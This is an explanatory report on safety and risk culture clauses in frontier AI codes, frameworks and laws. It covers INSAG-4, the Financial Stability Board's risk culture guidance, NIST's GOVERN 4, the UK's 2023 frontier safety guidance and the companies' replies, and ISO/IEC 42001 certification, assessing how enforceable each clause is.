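# Safety and risk culture provisions in frontier AI codes, frameworks and laws

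## What a culture provision is and what would make it enforceable

A culture provision is a clause about how a frontier AI developer should run as an organisation. Frontier AI developers are companies that build AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Since 2023, governments and standards bodies have asked these companies to test their models for dangerous abilities and add safeguards before release. Through culture provisions, they have also asked that a named person answer for each risk, that senior managers take it seriously, that staff know enough to notice it, and that engineers who think a release should wait can say so without losing their careers.

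Culture provisions appear in government guidance, company pledges, international standards, the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the EU Code) and American state laws, and many are not binding. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some practices into law. According to the report, twelve companies published or updated a safety framework in 2025, which is a document that explains how a company will manage severe risks from its models.

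The term "safety culture" comes from nuclear power and "risk culture" from banking. Both predate frontier AI, and they do not mean quite the same thing.

### Safety culture and risk culture

The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced the term "safety culture" in its 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident. The term spread before it had a fixed meaning, so the group defined it in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), usually known by its series number, INSAG-4. INSAG-4 defines safety culture as the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" which ensures that nuclear safety issues get the attention they warrant, "as an overriding priority".

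The group meant attitudes as well as structures. Structures include a written safety policy, clear lines of responsibility, training, audits, and a safety unit that reports to senior management. Staff have to respond to these with what the group called a questioning attitude. It wrote that good practices are not enough if people apply them mechanically.

Financial regulators took up a similar idea after the 2008 crash. The Financial Stability Board (2014), which brings together national financial authorities, called weak risk culture a root cause of the crisis and published guidance on how supervisors should assess it. The Board defines risk culture as an institution's norms, attitudes and behaviours related to risk awareness, risk taking and risk management. In a sound risk culture, people spot risks that exceed the institution's risk appetite (the amount of risk it has chosen to accept),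 report them to senior staff and deal with them in time. The Board deliberately set no "target" culture.

Suppose a developer has a perfect written procedure for halting a release. Any researcher who sees a worrying test result may file a stop request, and a named executive must answer within a day. But nobody has ever filed one, because everyone remembers that the last person who voiced doubts before a launch lost their project. This company has much of the structure that INSAG-4 describes, but it has no safety culture, because worrying results don't get the attention they warrant. It also has no sound risk culture, because the risks never reach the people who decide.

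Suppose instead that staff are not afraid, and the stop request reaches the board. The board, fully informed, releases the model anyway because the danger is within the risk appetite it set beforehand. A bank supervisor could call that a sound risk culture. The INSAG-4 definition leaves the question open, because the nuclear experts wanted safety to override production schedules where necessary. *Feedback on the FSB's Consultative Document*, by Ashby, Power and Palermo, argued that a firm could take risks aggressively and still have a sound risk culture by the FSB's own indicators. If society dislikes such a firm, its complaint is about the firm's appetite for risk rather than its risk culture. The distinction matters for AI because the EU Code's measure on healthy risk culture uses the bankers' term.

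### Why governments regulate management

A government that wants safer products can tell firms what equipment to use or what result to achieve. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) described a third option, which is to regulate how firms plan. The firm must identify its own hazards, decide how to control them, write the plan down, train its people and check whether the plan works.

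It makes sense to prescribe equipment when firms are similar and their technology is stable, and to prescribe results when an inspector can measure them cheaply. Coglianese and Lazer argued that when neither condition holds, regulating management may be the best approach available, because the firm knows far more about its own processes than the government does. For example, American meat inspectors used to look at and smell carcasses, which does not detect microbes. Laboratory tests do, but perishable meat sometimes has to ship before the results come back. So in 1996 the Department of Agriculture required each plant to find the points in its process where contamination could occur and to set limits there.

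Frontier AI fits this description. The technology changes within months, developers understand their models better than any government does, and regulators cannot measure a catastrophe that has not yet happened. Coglianese and Crum (2025) make this case in *Leashes, not guardrails*. They think fixed barriers are unrealistic for AI and prefer flexible "leashes", but warn that a leash protects others only while a human keeps a firm grip on it.

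Culture provisions are among the softer rules of this kind. For example, a rule that employees should feel able to say a company's plan is failing concerns culture, whereas the requirement to write that plan concerns management.

### The objection that firms will comply on paper

The standard objection is that firms will write the documents and change nothing else. Coglianese and Lazer took it seriously enough to model it.

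In their model, a firm first decides whether to plan, at a cost *C*. Only after planning does it learn *M*, its net payoff from carrying out the plan, which may be negative. The regulator controls two expected penalties: *P1* for failing to plan, and *P2* for planning and then not acting. A firm carries out its plan when *M* is greater than minus *P2*. If *M* is positive, a duty to plan is enough, because the firm discovers that the safety measure benefits it and carries it out. If *M* is negative, a duty to plan produces only a plan, unless *P2* exceeds the loss. Because *P2* is an expected penalty, it depends on the chance of detection as well as the size of the fine, so even a huge fine adds little to it if nobody can prove the violation.

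Penalties can also discourage firms from looking for hazards. In one of Coglianese and Lazer's examples, a firm sees a 10% chance that planning will reveal a way to save $1 million, so planning is worth up to $100,000 to it. If there is also a 10% chance that planning will reveal a hazard which the regulator then forces the firm to fix for $2 million, the expected value drops to minus $100,000, and the firm would rather not plan. They concluded that a duty to act on plans needs some duty to plan alongside it.

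The early record of the food rules gives the objectors considerable support. The Department of Agriculture reviewed 47 meat and poultry plants in depth in 2000 and 2001 and found significant violations in 44, nearly always because the hazard analysis was incomplete. Its inspectors were present in these plants continuously and could check whether a plant followed its plan, but they lacked the expertise to judge whether the plan was adequate.

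The reply is that flawed plans may still have helped. After the rules took effect, Salmonella in sampled meat fell by roughly 10 to 60%, depending on the product. Coglianese and Lazer acknowledged that these before-and-after figures do not control for other causes, so the figures are weak evidence that the rules caused the drop. The stronger argument is that other kinds of rule would probably do no better where nobody can measure the result or identify the right technology.

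That reply applies only partly to culture, which is harder to inspect than a plan. After studying banks and insurers for 18 months, Ashby and his co-authors described a "paradox of formalisation", in which one firm may seem to have a worse risk culture than another only because the other documents what it does better. Something close to this has already happened in AI. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company 75% for having a strong risk culture based on what its framework says, because the text explicitly mentions embedding risk-aware practices in daily work. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) also warns against treating culture as an operating system that a company can install. It argues that culture affects which safety actions people regard as legitimate, such as a junior operator overruling a senior one, but does not carry out those actions.

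Still, outsiders can learn something about culture if they have enough access. The nuclear experts looked for tangible signs of intangible attitudes and supplied questions to help find them, but warned against using the questions as a yes/no checklist. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes how the IAEA visits nuclear sites to review documents and procedures, and reports proposals for similar audits of AI developers. Surveys can help too. *Empirical Analysis of Risk Culture in Financial Institutions* covered 113 business units in three large banks and found that in units with stronger risk culture scores, people generally spoke up more and manipulated controls less. This correlation suggests that the scores track something real, but it doesn't show a regulator how to raise them. For AI, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that auditors check whether a developer actively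 looks for hidden weaknesses before they cause incidents, and not just whether it has safety policies. Auditors would need internal access to the company to check this.

### Five kinds of instrument

The same words can carry very different legal weight depending on the document that contains them.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | What normally follows from a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Nobody | Nothing directly, though an inspector or court may treat it as a picture of good practice |
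| Voluntary pledge | Companies that sign, as a matter of reputation | Bad publicity, and possibly legal trouble if the company misled customers |
| Certifiable standard | Organisations that seek a certificate, or whose contracts demand one | The auditor records a failure and the certifier may withhold or withdraw the certificate |
| Code of practice attached to a law | Companies that sign, while the law behind the code binds non-signatories too | The regulator may stop accepting the code as a sign of compliance and enforce the law itself |
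| Statute | Every company within its scope | The penalties in the statute, such as fines or court orders |

INSAG-4 and the Financial Stability Board's paper are guidance, while the EU Code is attached to a law. According to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), the Code requires signatories to define, allocate and document responsibility for assessing how they manage systemic risk, the EU's term for large-scale risks specific to the most advanced models.

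The line between binding and non-binding provisions is not always clear. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, publishes a non-binding guide to its seafood rules. A processor may ignore the guide but must then show scientifically that its own controls are adequate. Coglianese and Lazer warned that firms may come to treat such guidance as binding.

### The four enforceability questions

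The table covers whom an instrument binds and what follows from a breach. It cannot show whether anyone could establish that a breach took place. A full test of a culture provision needs four questions:

1. Whom does it bind?
2. What would count as a breach?
3. Who can obtain the evidence?
4. What follows from a breach?

A hypothetical statute could require developers to "promote a healthy culture" and to "give staff an anonymous reporting channel". If both clauses cover the same developers and carry the same fine, any difference in how enforceable they are comes from the wording.

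The duty to promote a healthy culture is hard to enforce because the clause does not define "healthy" or specify whether the promotion has to succeed. A company whose chief executive gives one speech a year about safety could claim to have complied. Coglianese and Lazer saw this problem with rules that demand "appropriate" procedures: neither the firm nor the inspector can be sure what the word covers, so inspectors struggle to enforce it in a non-arbitrary way, and a firm with a friendly inspector can exploit the ambiguity. Evidence of a breach would also be hard to obtain, since it consists of staff interviews, internal messages and records of decisions, nearly all of which the company holds. A regulator would need powers to demand documents and question employees, and would then have to defend a judgement about attitudes in court. Even if the regulator won, it is unclear what an order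 to improve the culture would require, or when the company would have obeyed it.

The reporting channel clause is much easier to enforce. A company breaches it if it has no channel, if some staff cannot use it, or if the channel reveals who they are. A single employee can testify to any of these failures, and an inspector can send a test message. A court can order the company to open a channel by a given date. The clause still does not specify whether contractors count as staff, or whether anyone has to read the messages. But a legislator can close gaps like these with another sentence or two, and some recent statutes on reporting channels include this detail.

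*From Principles to Rules* (2024) distinguishes principle-based from rule-based regulation partly by how specific the requirements are. By that measure, the culture clause is a principle and the channel clause is a rule. Drafters could move the culture clause closer to a rule by keeping "healthy culture" as the aim and adding a duty to survey staff anonymously every year and show the results to the board. The survey duty would be enforceable, but a healthy culture would be about as hard to prove as before, and the firm with the best paperwork might still appear to have the healthiest culture.

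### Enforceable and useful are different things

A clause that nobody can enforce may still change what companies do. The Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Act requires firms that use large amounts of toxic chemicals to plan how they could use less. It does not require them to carry out the plans, and the plans are confidential, so the public cannot use them to press firms to act. Yet in one survey cited by Coglianese and Lazer, about 80% of facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. That figure is self-reported and includes facilities that carried out only a few of their projects, but it is still higher than we would expect if firms complied only on paper. A vague culture clause could have a similar effect, because a safety manager could cite it when asking for staff or for a delay.

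Conversely, the developer whose researchers are afraid to file a stop request could comply in full with the channel clause just by opening an anonymous inbox. In a team of six, the content of a message may still identify its author. If nobody acts on the messages, staff will soon stop sending them, but the developer will still be in compliance.

Strict enforcement can damage the safety culture it is meant to protect. INSAG-4 says managers should discipline gross negligence, but never in a way that encourages people to conceal errors. Similarly, frank internal reports are the best evidence about a company's safety culture, but if regulators use them to justify fines, companies have a reason to write fewer of them. American environmental regulators faced this problem with companies' internal audits, and tried to assure firms that they would generally not use the audit documents against them.

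## 2023: government guidance in the United States and the United Kingdom

In January 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US technical standards agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework. NIST wrote it for any organisation that builds or uses AI, including frontier AI developers. The framework has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. The last three deal with finding, assessing and treating risks. Govern deals with the organisation itself, and under its fourth heading, GOVERN 4, NIST says teams should be "committed to a culture that considers and communicates AI risk".

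### GOVERN 4 and its playbook

GOVERN 4 has three parts. GOVERN 4.1 calls for policies and practices that foster a "critical thinking and safety-first mindset". GOVERN 4.2 calls for teams to document the risks and possible impacts of what they build, and to tell others about them. GOVERN 4.3 calls for practices that make it possible to test systems, spot incidents and share information. Only GOVERN 4.1 is about attitudes, and a company could do most of what the other two describe with good record-keeping.

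NIST's *Govern*, a chapter of the online playbook that accompanies the framework, suggests actions for each part. Under GOVERN 4.1 it recommends "effective challenge", a practice from American bank supervision in which experts question important design decisions and have the "authority and stature" to change them. This means that someone who objects to a launch must be able to alter it, not only voice the objection. NIST suggests audits, red-teaming (testers attack a system to find its weaknesses), or three "lines of defense", in which separate teams build the system, manage its risks and audit the result. It concedes that three separate teams may be impractical for a small organisation.

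NIST also suggests policies that "incentivize safety-first mindset", but does not say whether the incentive should be pay, promotion or praise. It further suggests "whistleblower protections for insiders who report on perceived serious problems". The word "perceived" seems to cover an employee who raises an honest alarm and turns out to be wrong. NIST does not specify what the protection consists of, or whether it extends to someone who goes to a regulator or a newspaper.

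Four of the five actions under GOVERN 4.1 begin with "Establish policies", so a developer could complete them by writing policies and still promote the employees who ship products fastest. The documentation items NIST proposes, such as whether processes for reporting incidents and near-misses are "documented and available", have the same weakness.

None of this is compulsory. NIST invites organisations to borrow "as many – or as few" of the playbook's suggestions as suit them. Some frontier AI developers use the framework. By October 2023, Microsoft had committed to implementing it, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, lists the NIST framework among the standards that inform the company's approach. We can't tell from this whether anyone at those companies can stop a launch. NIST is now revising the framework and plans to update the playbook afterwards.

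### The Berkeley profile

NIST wrote its guidance for everyone, so developers of the largest models need a more specific version. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, from the University of California, Berkeley, is one such version. In it, Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) adapt NIST's guidance and mark some steps as high priority. They expect anyone who uses the profile to take at least those steps.

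Only two of the high-priority steps come from the Govern function. In the first, GOVERN 2.1, NIST asks for roles, responsibilities and lines of communication that are clear throughout the organisation. Barrett and colleagues instead emphasise how companies divide the work between them. They want a developer to do whatever risk assessment it has the information and ability to do, especially where it is much better placed than others in the supply chain. For example, a developer that can test whether its model helps people make weapons should not leave that to a start-up building an app on the model. In the second, GOVERN 4.2, they want developers to include the risks they have identified in their reports to customers, regulators and affected communities, for instance in a system card, which describes a model's abilities, tests and dangers.

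The profile and the framework it is based on are both voluntary. The profile's high-priority list includes red-teaming and formal go/no-go decisions but omits GOVERN 4.1, the part of GOVERN 4 most clearly about culture. A developer that did only what is on the list would therefore not need to reward caution or protect whistleblowers. The omission is defensible because outsiders cannot inspect a developer's mindset as they can a system card.

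### The British menu

The United Kingdom hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Five days before it opened, the government published a guide to what a frontier AI developer's safety policy might contain. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) sets out nine processes:

1. responsible capability scaling
2. model evaluations and red-teaming
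3. model reporting and information sharing
4. security controls, including for model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model)
5. a reporting structure for vulnerabilities
6. identifiers of AI-generated material
7. research on the risks of AI
8. preventing and monitoring misuse
9. controls and audits of training data

The government called the document a "potential menu for a very small number of AI organisations". It said it was not "suggesting or mandating any particular combination of policies" and that companies were best placed to decide which practices applied to them.

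The menu has no separate item on company governance. Most of the government's guidance on the subject is under responsible capability scaling. In this process, a developer decides in advance how much risk it will accept, ties specific safeguards to each level of danger, and prepares to pause if a model reaches a level before that level's safeguards are ready. The last of its seven practices is to "commit to robust internal accountability and governance mechanisms, alongside external verification". Other clauses on governance are scattered through the document.

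| Subject | Wording | Process |
|---|---|---|
| Board approval | "board sign-off for the responsible capability scaling policy" | Capability scaling |
| Individual responsibility | "named individual accountability for key decisions" | Capability scaling |
| Internal challenge | "internal checks and balances", which may include "thoughtful separation of roles within risk management" | Capability scaling |
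| Attitude to predictions | "a culture that takes seriously the significant uncertainty" behind them | Capability scaling |
| Telling governments who does what | "which teams and individuals are involved at different stages" | Capability scaling |
| Telling governments how the company is run | "how internal governance processes are set up" | Reporting |
| Leadership and training | "a positive security culture where leaders demonstrate good security practice" | Security |
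| Board responsibility for security | "board-level responsibility for protective security" | Security |
| Authority in an emergency | "clarify the approvals needed to roll back a model" | Misuse |

The word "culture" appears only in the two clauses shown in the table. The clause on uncertainty comes closest to what a bank supervisor would call risk culture, because it concerns how people treat a forecast that may be wrong. The other clause is about protecting systems from attack. The rest of the document addresses culture only implicitly, through boards, roles and approvals.

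In its passage on risk governance, the government singled out checks and balances as most important, but it did not explain who should check whom or what happens when the person checking is overruled. Its guidance on risk thresholds may do more to help staff challenge decisions. The government wanted thresholds precise enough that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed one. An engineer who objects to a launch is in a much stronger position if they can point to a crossed threshold instead of a general unease.

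The largest gap in the British guidance is the lack of protection for staff who report problems. NIST used the word "insiders" for employees who may need such protection, while the British guidance used it for employees whom a hostile state or criminal might recruit, and recommended screening and monitoring them. That advice is sensible, since model weights are worth stealing. The government also recommended legal safe harbour for security researchers who report vulnerabilities, and discussed how to give outsiders an incentive to do so, but it offered no equivalent for an employee who thinks the company is ignoring its own risk policy. Nor did it discuss how pay or promotion might reward caution.

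### What the companies published

The UK government asked leading companies to describe their policies in the same nine areas, and published answers from seven: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. These were not replies to the finished guidance. Anthropic's *Our response to the UK Government's internal AI safety policy enquiries* (2023) gives the date of its letter as 5 October, three weeks before the guidance came out, although the government showed the companies the document before publishing it. The answers are therefore better evidence of what companies already did, or planned to do, than of what the guidance changed.

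On scaling, Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* describes a ladder of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms. Anthropic committed to pausing if its models outgrew its safety measures. The answer is silent on the board, on roles and on staff channels, but it points to the Responsible Scaling Policy that the company had published in September, which covers all three. In that policy Anthropic promised that:

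- the board would approve any change, after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust
- a Responsible Scaling Officer would report to the board and the trust every quarter, "explicitly noting any deficiencies"
- staff would be able to report non-compliance anonymously, under a policy to be introduced "as part of reaching ASL-3"

Anthropic placed its models of the time at ASL-2, so under the third promise it could wait until they reached the more dangerous ASL-3 level before opening the anonymous channel. But a company relies on its own evaluators to find out that a model has reached ASL-3, and an evaluator may most need the channel when a manager insists that the model has not.

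Google DeepMind (2023) relied on committees. Its Responsibility and Safety Council, a rotating group of senior leaders, had met regularly for more than five years. The council read a safety assessment of each model that might pose risks and recommended whether work should proceed, and on what conditions. Google also had a Responsible AI Council of senior executives for novel and high-risk issues. This arrangement had a longer track record than Anthropic's, but the Responsibility and Safety Council's power to recommend left open who made the final decision. Google (2026) has since described a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind that approves model releases.

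Anthropic's policy made one person responsible for telling the board about failures, which makes it easier to hold someone accountable. Google DeepMind gave a group of leaders a regular opportunity to object, and a single executive would find it harder to pressure a group than one officer. Both arrangements are consistent with the British guidance, which includes named individuals and checks and balances.

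Microsoft (2023) came closest to naming individuals. Its Responsible AI Council was co-chaired by its president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott. Microsoft also supported a licensing regime for frontier models, which would have gone well beyond any option in the government guidance. It ran a joint Deployment Safety Board with OpenAI, which OpenAI (2023) described as approving either company's decision to deploy a model above a certain capability. This gave the board real power over deployment, but OpenAI acknowledged that it did not focus on earlier decisions, such as whether to train a model. For its own governance, OpenAI mostly pointed to a forthcoming Preparedness Framework, which would set up a structure for "accountability and oversight" and which it published in December 2023.

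### What the reviewers looked for

Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues scored six of the seven companies, all but Inflection, within days. They gave each company up to two points for each of the 42 practices in the guidance. Anthropic came first with 82%, followed by Google DeepMind and Microsoft with 75% each, OpenAI with 74%, Amazon with 58% and Meta with 48%.

These scores are very weak evidence about governance. Internal accountability and external verification share one practice, worth at most 2 points out of 84, so a company that failed it completely could still have scored 98%. The reviewers also noted that every company met the practice of conducting safety research, and suspected that the government had written it too broadly. The phrase "robust and meaningful accountability mechanisms" may also be too broad, since almost any large company could claim to have them.

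The following spring, *Responsible Scaling* (Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues, 2024) compared Anthropic's policy with the guidance on capability scaling, which it divided into 27 recommendations. Each of the four researchers picked the ones they thought a scaling policy needed to reduce catastrophic risk substantially, and they analysed the seven that at least two had picked. These cover risk assessment, monitoring, thresholds, mitigations, alerting governments, preparing to pause and verification. External verification was the only one selected from the practice that includes board sign-off and named accountability. In *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) criticised the government's request for leaving out independent risk assessments and judged none of the company policies close to adequate.

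There is a good case for these priorities, because a board can approve a bad policy and a named executive can be accountable for a threshold that is far too high. Anderson-Samways and colleagues thought Anthropic's thresholds probably did allow more risk than other industries tolerate. But a good threshold only works if someone runs the tests honestly, reports a bad result, and gets a decision from people who would rather launch. External verification covers part of this if the verifier sees what the staff see.

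### The Hiroshima code

On 30 October 2023, three days after the British guidance, the G7 countries published the Hiroshima code, a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. Its governance clause recommends that they adopt and disclose policies on governance and risk management, including accountability processes, and train staff in their duties and in how the organisation manages risk. This goes further than the British document, which recommends training only in connection with security. The code is vaguer about who should be accountable, with no equivalent of board sign-off or a named individual. Companies can now report through the OECD, in their own words, on how they follow the code.

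### Could anyone enforce the British text?

The guidance is not binding. A week before a summit, the seven companies published their policies because a minister had asked them to and they wanted to attend on good terms.

No one could show a breach either. Accountability mechanisms "may include" board sign-off, so a company whose board has never seen its scaling policy has only declined one example. Board sign-off would make a good rule, because the minutes would show whether the board voted. If the clause said "must" instead of "may" and specified which decisions need a named person, a court could apply most of it. "Thoughtful separation of roles" would need much more redrafting.

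The government suggested that companies tell the authorities how their internal governance works and update the information about every 12 months. Officials could then have compared these accounts with events. But the guidance gave them no power to demand the information, and the government admitted that the relevant authorities might not exist yet. The only consequence for a company that ignored the suggested practices was a poor rating from researchers such as Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues.

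### What became of it

The idea of capability scaling spread quickly. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish policies of this kind and be accountable for them. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* counts eleven companies that have followed Anthropic's example, and traces parts of the Californian, New York and EU rules to such policies. Anthropic, whose policy came out before the British guidance, deserves much of the credit.

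The company policies have also proved easy to change. City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* reported in February 2026 that Anthropic would no longer halt a potentially dangerous model if a competitor had already released a similar one. The 2023 policy required board approval for changes, which makes someone accountable for weakening the policy but does not prevent the company from doing so.

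In Britain, the guidance has no real successor on governance. The government's voluntary code of practice on the cyber security of AI, published in January 2025, covers staff awareness and training, but only for security. In February 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, presented a shift of emphasis from safety towards security and growth as the "logical next step" in responsible AI development (Fortune, 2025).

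Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto binding regulation for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. As of early December 2026, the United Kingdom has no such law. Business Quarter reported that month that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants international principles to come before a dedicated bill, and that Britain will pursue those principles through its G20 presidency in 2027.

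## ISO/IEC 42001: leadership, competence and awareness as auditable requirements

In December 2023, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 42001. It is a management system standard, so it sets requirements for how an organisation directs and checks its work, not for the product. To meet it, an organisation needs an AI policy, people responsible for carrying the policy out, a method for assessing risks, and a routine for finding and correcting its own failures. The organisation itself decides how much risk is acceptable.

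ISO/IEC 42001 is voluntary, like the British guidance, but outside auditors can check whether a company meets it. ISO uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. To be certified, a company has to meet every requirement that applies to it.

### What the clauses require

India's edition, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), reproduces the international text without changes. Much of the wording is not specific to AI, because ISO uses the same clause numbers, titles and core text in all its recent management standards. A company with an information security certificate will therefore already have done much of the work on leadership, competence and audits.

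Ten provisions of ISO/IEC 42001 relate to culture. The standard requires records for some of them. For the rest, the table lists the evidence an auditor would normally look for.

| Provision | What the organisation must do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1 Leadership and commitment | Top management provides resources, makes the system part of normal business and tells staff why it matters | Interviews with executives, budgets, messages to staff |
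| 5.2 AI policy | Top management sets a policy that includes commitments to meet applicable requirements and keep improving the system | The written policy (compulsory) and signs that staff received it |
| 5.3 Roles and authorities | Top management assigns responsibilities, including the job of reporting to it on how the system performs | Organisation charts, job descriptions, the reports themselves |
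| 7.2 Competence | It works out what skills people need and makes sure they have them | Records of education, training or experience (compulsory) |
| 7.3 Awareness | It ensures that people who work under its control know the AI policy, their own contribution and the implications of not conforming | Mainly interviews, since attendance lists only show who was in the room |
| 9.2 Internal audit | Impartial auditors check the system at planned intervals and report to relevant managers | The audit programme and its results (compulsory) |
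| 9.3 Management review | Top management reviews the system, including trends in failures and audit results | A record of what the review decided (compulsory) |
| 10.2 Nonconformity | It corrects a failure, looks for the cause and checks that the remedy worked | Records of the failure, the action and the result (compulsory) |
| A.3.2 Roles and responsibilities | It defines and allocates AI roles according to its needs | A list of roles that covers areas such as safety and security |
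| A.3.3 Reporting of concerns | It sets up a process for reporting concerns about its role with respect to an AI system | The procedure, and a log of reports and responses |

Clause 5.1 mentions culture only in a note. According to the note, "establishing, encouraging and modelling" a culture of responsible AI "can be an important demonstration" of leadership. Because "can" does not express a requirement, an auditor cannot fail a company for having a bad culture, although they can fail it if its executives never gave the AI management system a budget.

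Clause 7.2 lets the company decide which skills are necessary, and the auditor mostly compares people's records with the company's list. If that list omits the ability to interpret tests of a model's biological weapons capabilities, the auditor would have to argue that the list was inadequate, which is much harder than spotting a missing training record.

The clauses on internal audit and management review also do not require anyone to report to a governing body, such as a board of directors, although the standard defines the term. Internal auditors report to "relevant managers", and top management reviews the system.

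The last two provisions in the table come from Annex A, a list of controls that companies can use to treat their risks. A company may leave out any control it considers unnecessary if it justifies the omission in a document called a statement of applicability. A frontier AI developer would struggle to justify leaving out the control on reporting concerns, but it could adopt a weak version, because the details are in Annex B, where ISO uses "should".

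Those details are good. Annex B recommends a channel that:

- offers confidentiality, anonymity or both
- is open to contractors as well as employees
- has qualified staff with powers to investigate
- can escalate a report to management promptly
- protects both the people who report and the people who investigate from reprisals

Annex B's guidance on protecting staff who report problems is more specific than either the British guidance or NIST's playbook. However, companies do not have to document or justify which parts of Annex B they ignore. A developer could open a reporting channel with no anonymity and still meet the requirement to have one.

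### How a company gets and keeps a certificate

A company can follow ISO/IEC 42001 without involving anyone else. To get an accredited certificate, it hires a certification body (usually a private firm) that a national accreditation body oversees. Certifiers follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general rules for certifying management systems, and ISO/IEC 42006, which ISO (2025) published in July to add requirements for AI. The *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), from India's National Accreditation Board for Certification Bodies (NABCB), is a checklist for certifiers that sets out both.

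The process has seven steps:

1. The company proposes a scope: the activities, products and sites that the certificate will cover.
2. In stage 1 of the audit, the auditors study the company's documents and judge whether it is ready for stage 2.
3. In stage 2, they use interviews, observation and records to check whether the system works and whether the company follows its own policies. They examine a sample and have to tell the company so.
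4. They record each failure, or nonconformity, against a specific requirement. A major nonconformity affects the system's ability to achieve its intended results, and a minor one does not.
5. Someone who took no part in the audit decides whether to grant the certificate. The certifier must first verify that the company has corrected any major nonconformity. For a minor one, it only has to accept the company's plan.
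6. Auditors return for a surveillance audit in each of the next two years, and for a recertification audit in the third.
7. If the company fails persistently or seriously, or refuses an audit, the certifier suspends the certificate. A company that does not fix the problem in time, usually within six months, loses the certificate or has its scope reduced.

A reduced scope excludes the part of the company that failed, so the company can keep its certificate for everything else.

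The original choice of scope matters even more, because it changes who counts as top management. If a developer seeks a certificate only for the division that sells access to its models, top management under the standard's definitions is whoever runs that division. Clause 5.1 then places no duty on the chief executive who decides when to release a model.

ISO/IEC 42006 limits this freedom. The certifier must ensure that the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system, and that the company's risk assessment covers its links with services that are partly outside the scope. A certifier could reasonably insist that training is a significant process for a chatbot. But it might instead accept the research department as an outside supplier to the sales division, in which case the auditors may never interview a researcher.

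The company also agrees the audit dates in advance, may object to individual auditors, and normally provides each auditor with a guide, who may arrange the interviews. Guides must not influence the audit, but an engineer with doubts about a launch is unlikely to raise them in front of a colleague from compliance. Certifiers can visit at short notice to investigate a complaint, and must protect the complainant's confidentiality. An employee could presumably complain this way, though the certifier must at some point refer a valid complaint to the company.

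Most of what ISO/IEC 42006 adds concerns the certifiers. Each auditor needs at least four years' experience in IT or data protection, at least one year's experience related to AI systems, 24 hours of relevant training and some auditing experience. The certifier may not advise its client on AI management or risk management, carry out the client's internal audits or outsource its own. If the client wants to withhold source code or other sensitive material, the certifier must decide whether it can do a proper audit without that material, and refuse to begin if it can't. These rules are sensible, but one year of AI experience is little preparation for judging a frontier developer's risk assessment, and the selection criteria do not include a background in safety culture.

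### When three engineers in ten do not know the policy

Suppose a developer's AI policy requires staff to report any unexpected dangerous ability in a model before customers get access to it. During the stage 2 audit, an auditor interviews ten engineers. Seven can explain this duty, while the other three know that the company has an AI policy but cannot say what they must do under it.

Clause 7.3 requires people to be aware of the policy and of their own contribution to making the management system effective. Someone who does not know about the duty to report can hardly know what they contribute, so the auditor has good grounds for recording a nonconformity. The company may argue that the three are aware of the policy because they knew it existed, and the standard does not define awareness, but this does not address the requirement about their contribution. If the company still disagrees,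 the auditor records the disagreement and refers it to the certifier.

The written finding would cite clause 7.3 and describe the ten interviews. The auditor may not suggest a cause or a solution, because that would be consultancy. The auditor then decides whether the nonconformity is minor or major, and no fixed number of engineers separates the two. If the three engineers are new and missed their induction, the nonconformity is probably minor. If they run the tests for dangerous abilities, or if nobody ever sent the policy to their department, the auditor could reasonably call it major, because the company cannot rely on hearing about a dangerous model.

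Ten interviews give only a rough estimate of how common the problem is. If three of the ten engineers did not know the policy, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all engineers who do not know it runs from about 7% to 65%, even if the auditor picked the ten at random from a large workforce. A clean result would also be weak evidence that engineers know the policy. If one engineer in ten did not know it, the auditor would still have a 35% chance of finding no problem in ten interviews.

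If the finding is minor, the company can receive its certificate after analysing the cause and submitting a plan. At the next surveillance audit, up to 12 months later, the auditors review what it did. By then the company may have trained every engineer, and all ten may give the right answer, but the auditor still wouldn't know whether any of them would report a dangerous ability in the week before a launch. The auditor could test this better by following a few past reports from the first message to the final decision, and control A.3.3 gives a reason to do so.

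### Which frontier developers hold certificates

At least two frontier AI developers, Anthropic and Google, say they hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. Anthropic (2025) announced in January 2025 that it had been certified by Schellman, an American firm. Anthropic wrote that it had policies for designing, developing and deploying AI systems responsibly, which could include training, but the announcement did not give the certificate's scope. Anthropic also lists the certificate in a help article about commercial products such as Claude for Work and its API, through which other companies' software uses its models. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) has an October 2025 entry for the certificate, also without a scope.

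Google Cloud announced its certification a month before Anthropic did, in *Google Cloud's commitment to responsible AI is now ISO/IEC certified*, a post by its head of risk and compliance, Manfra (2024). Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* lists Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app, but does not mention Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models.

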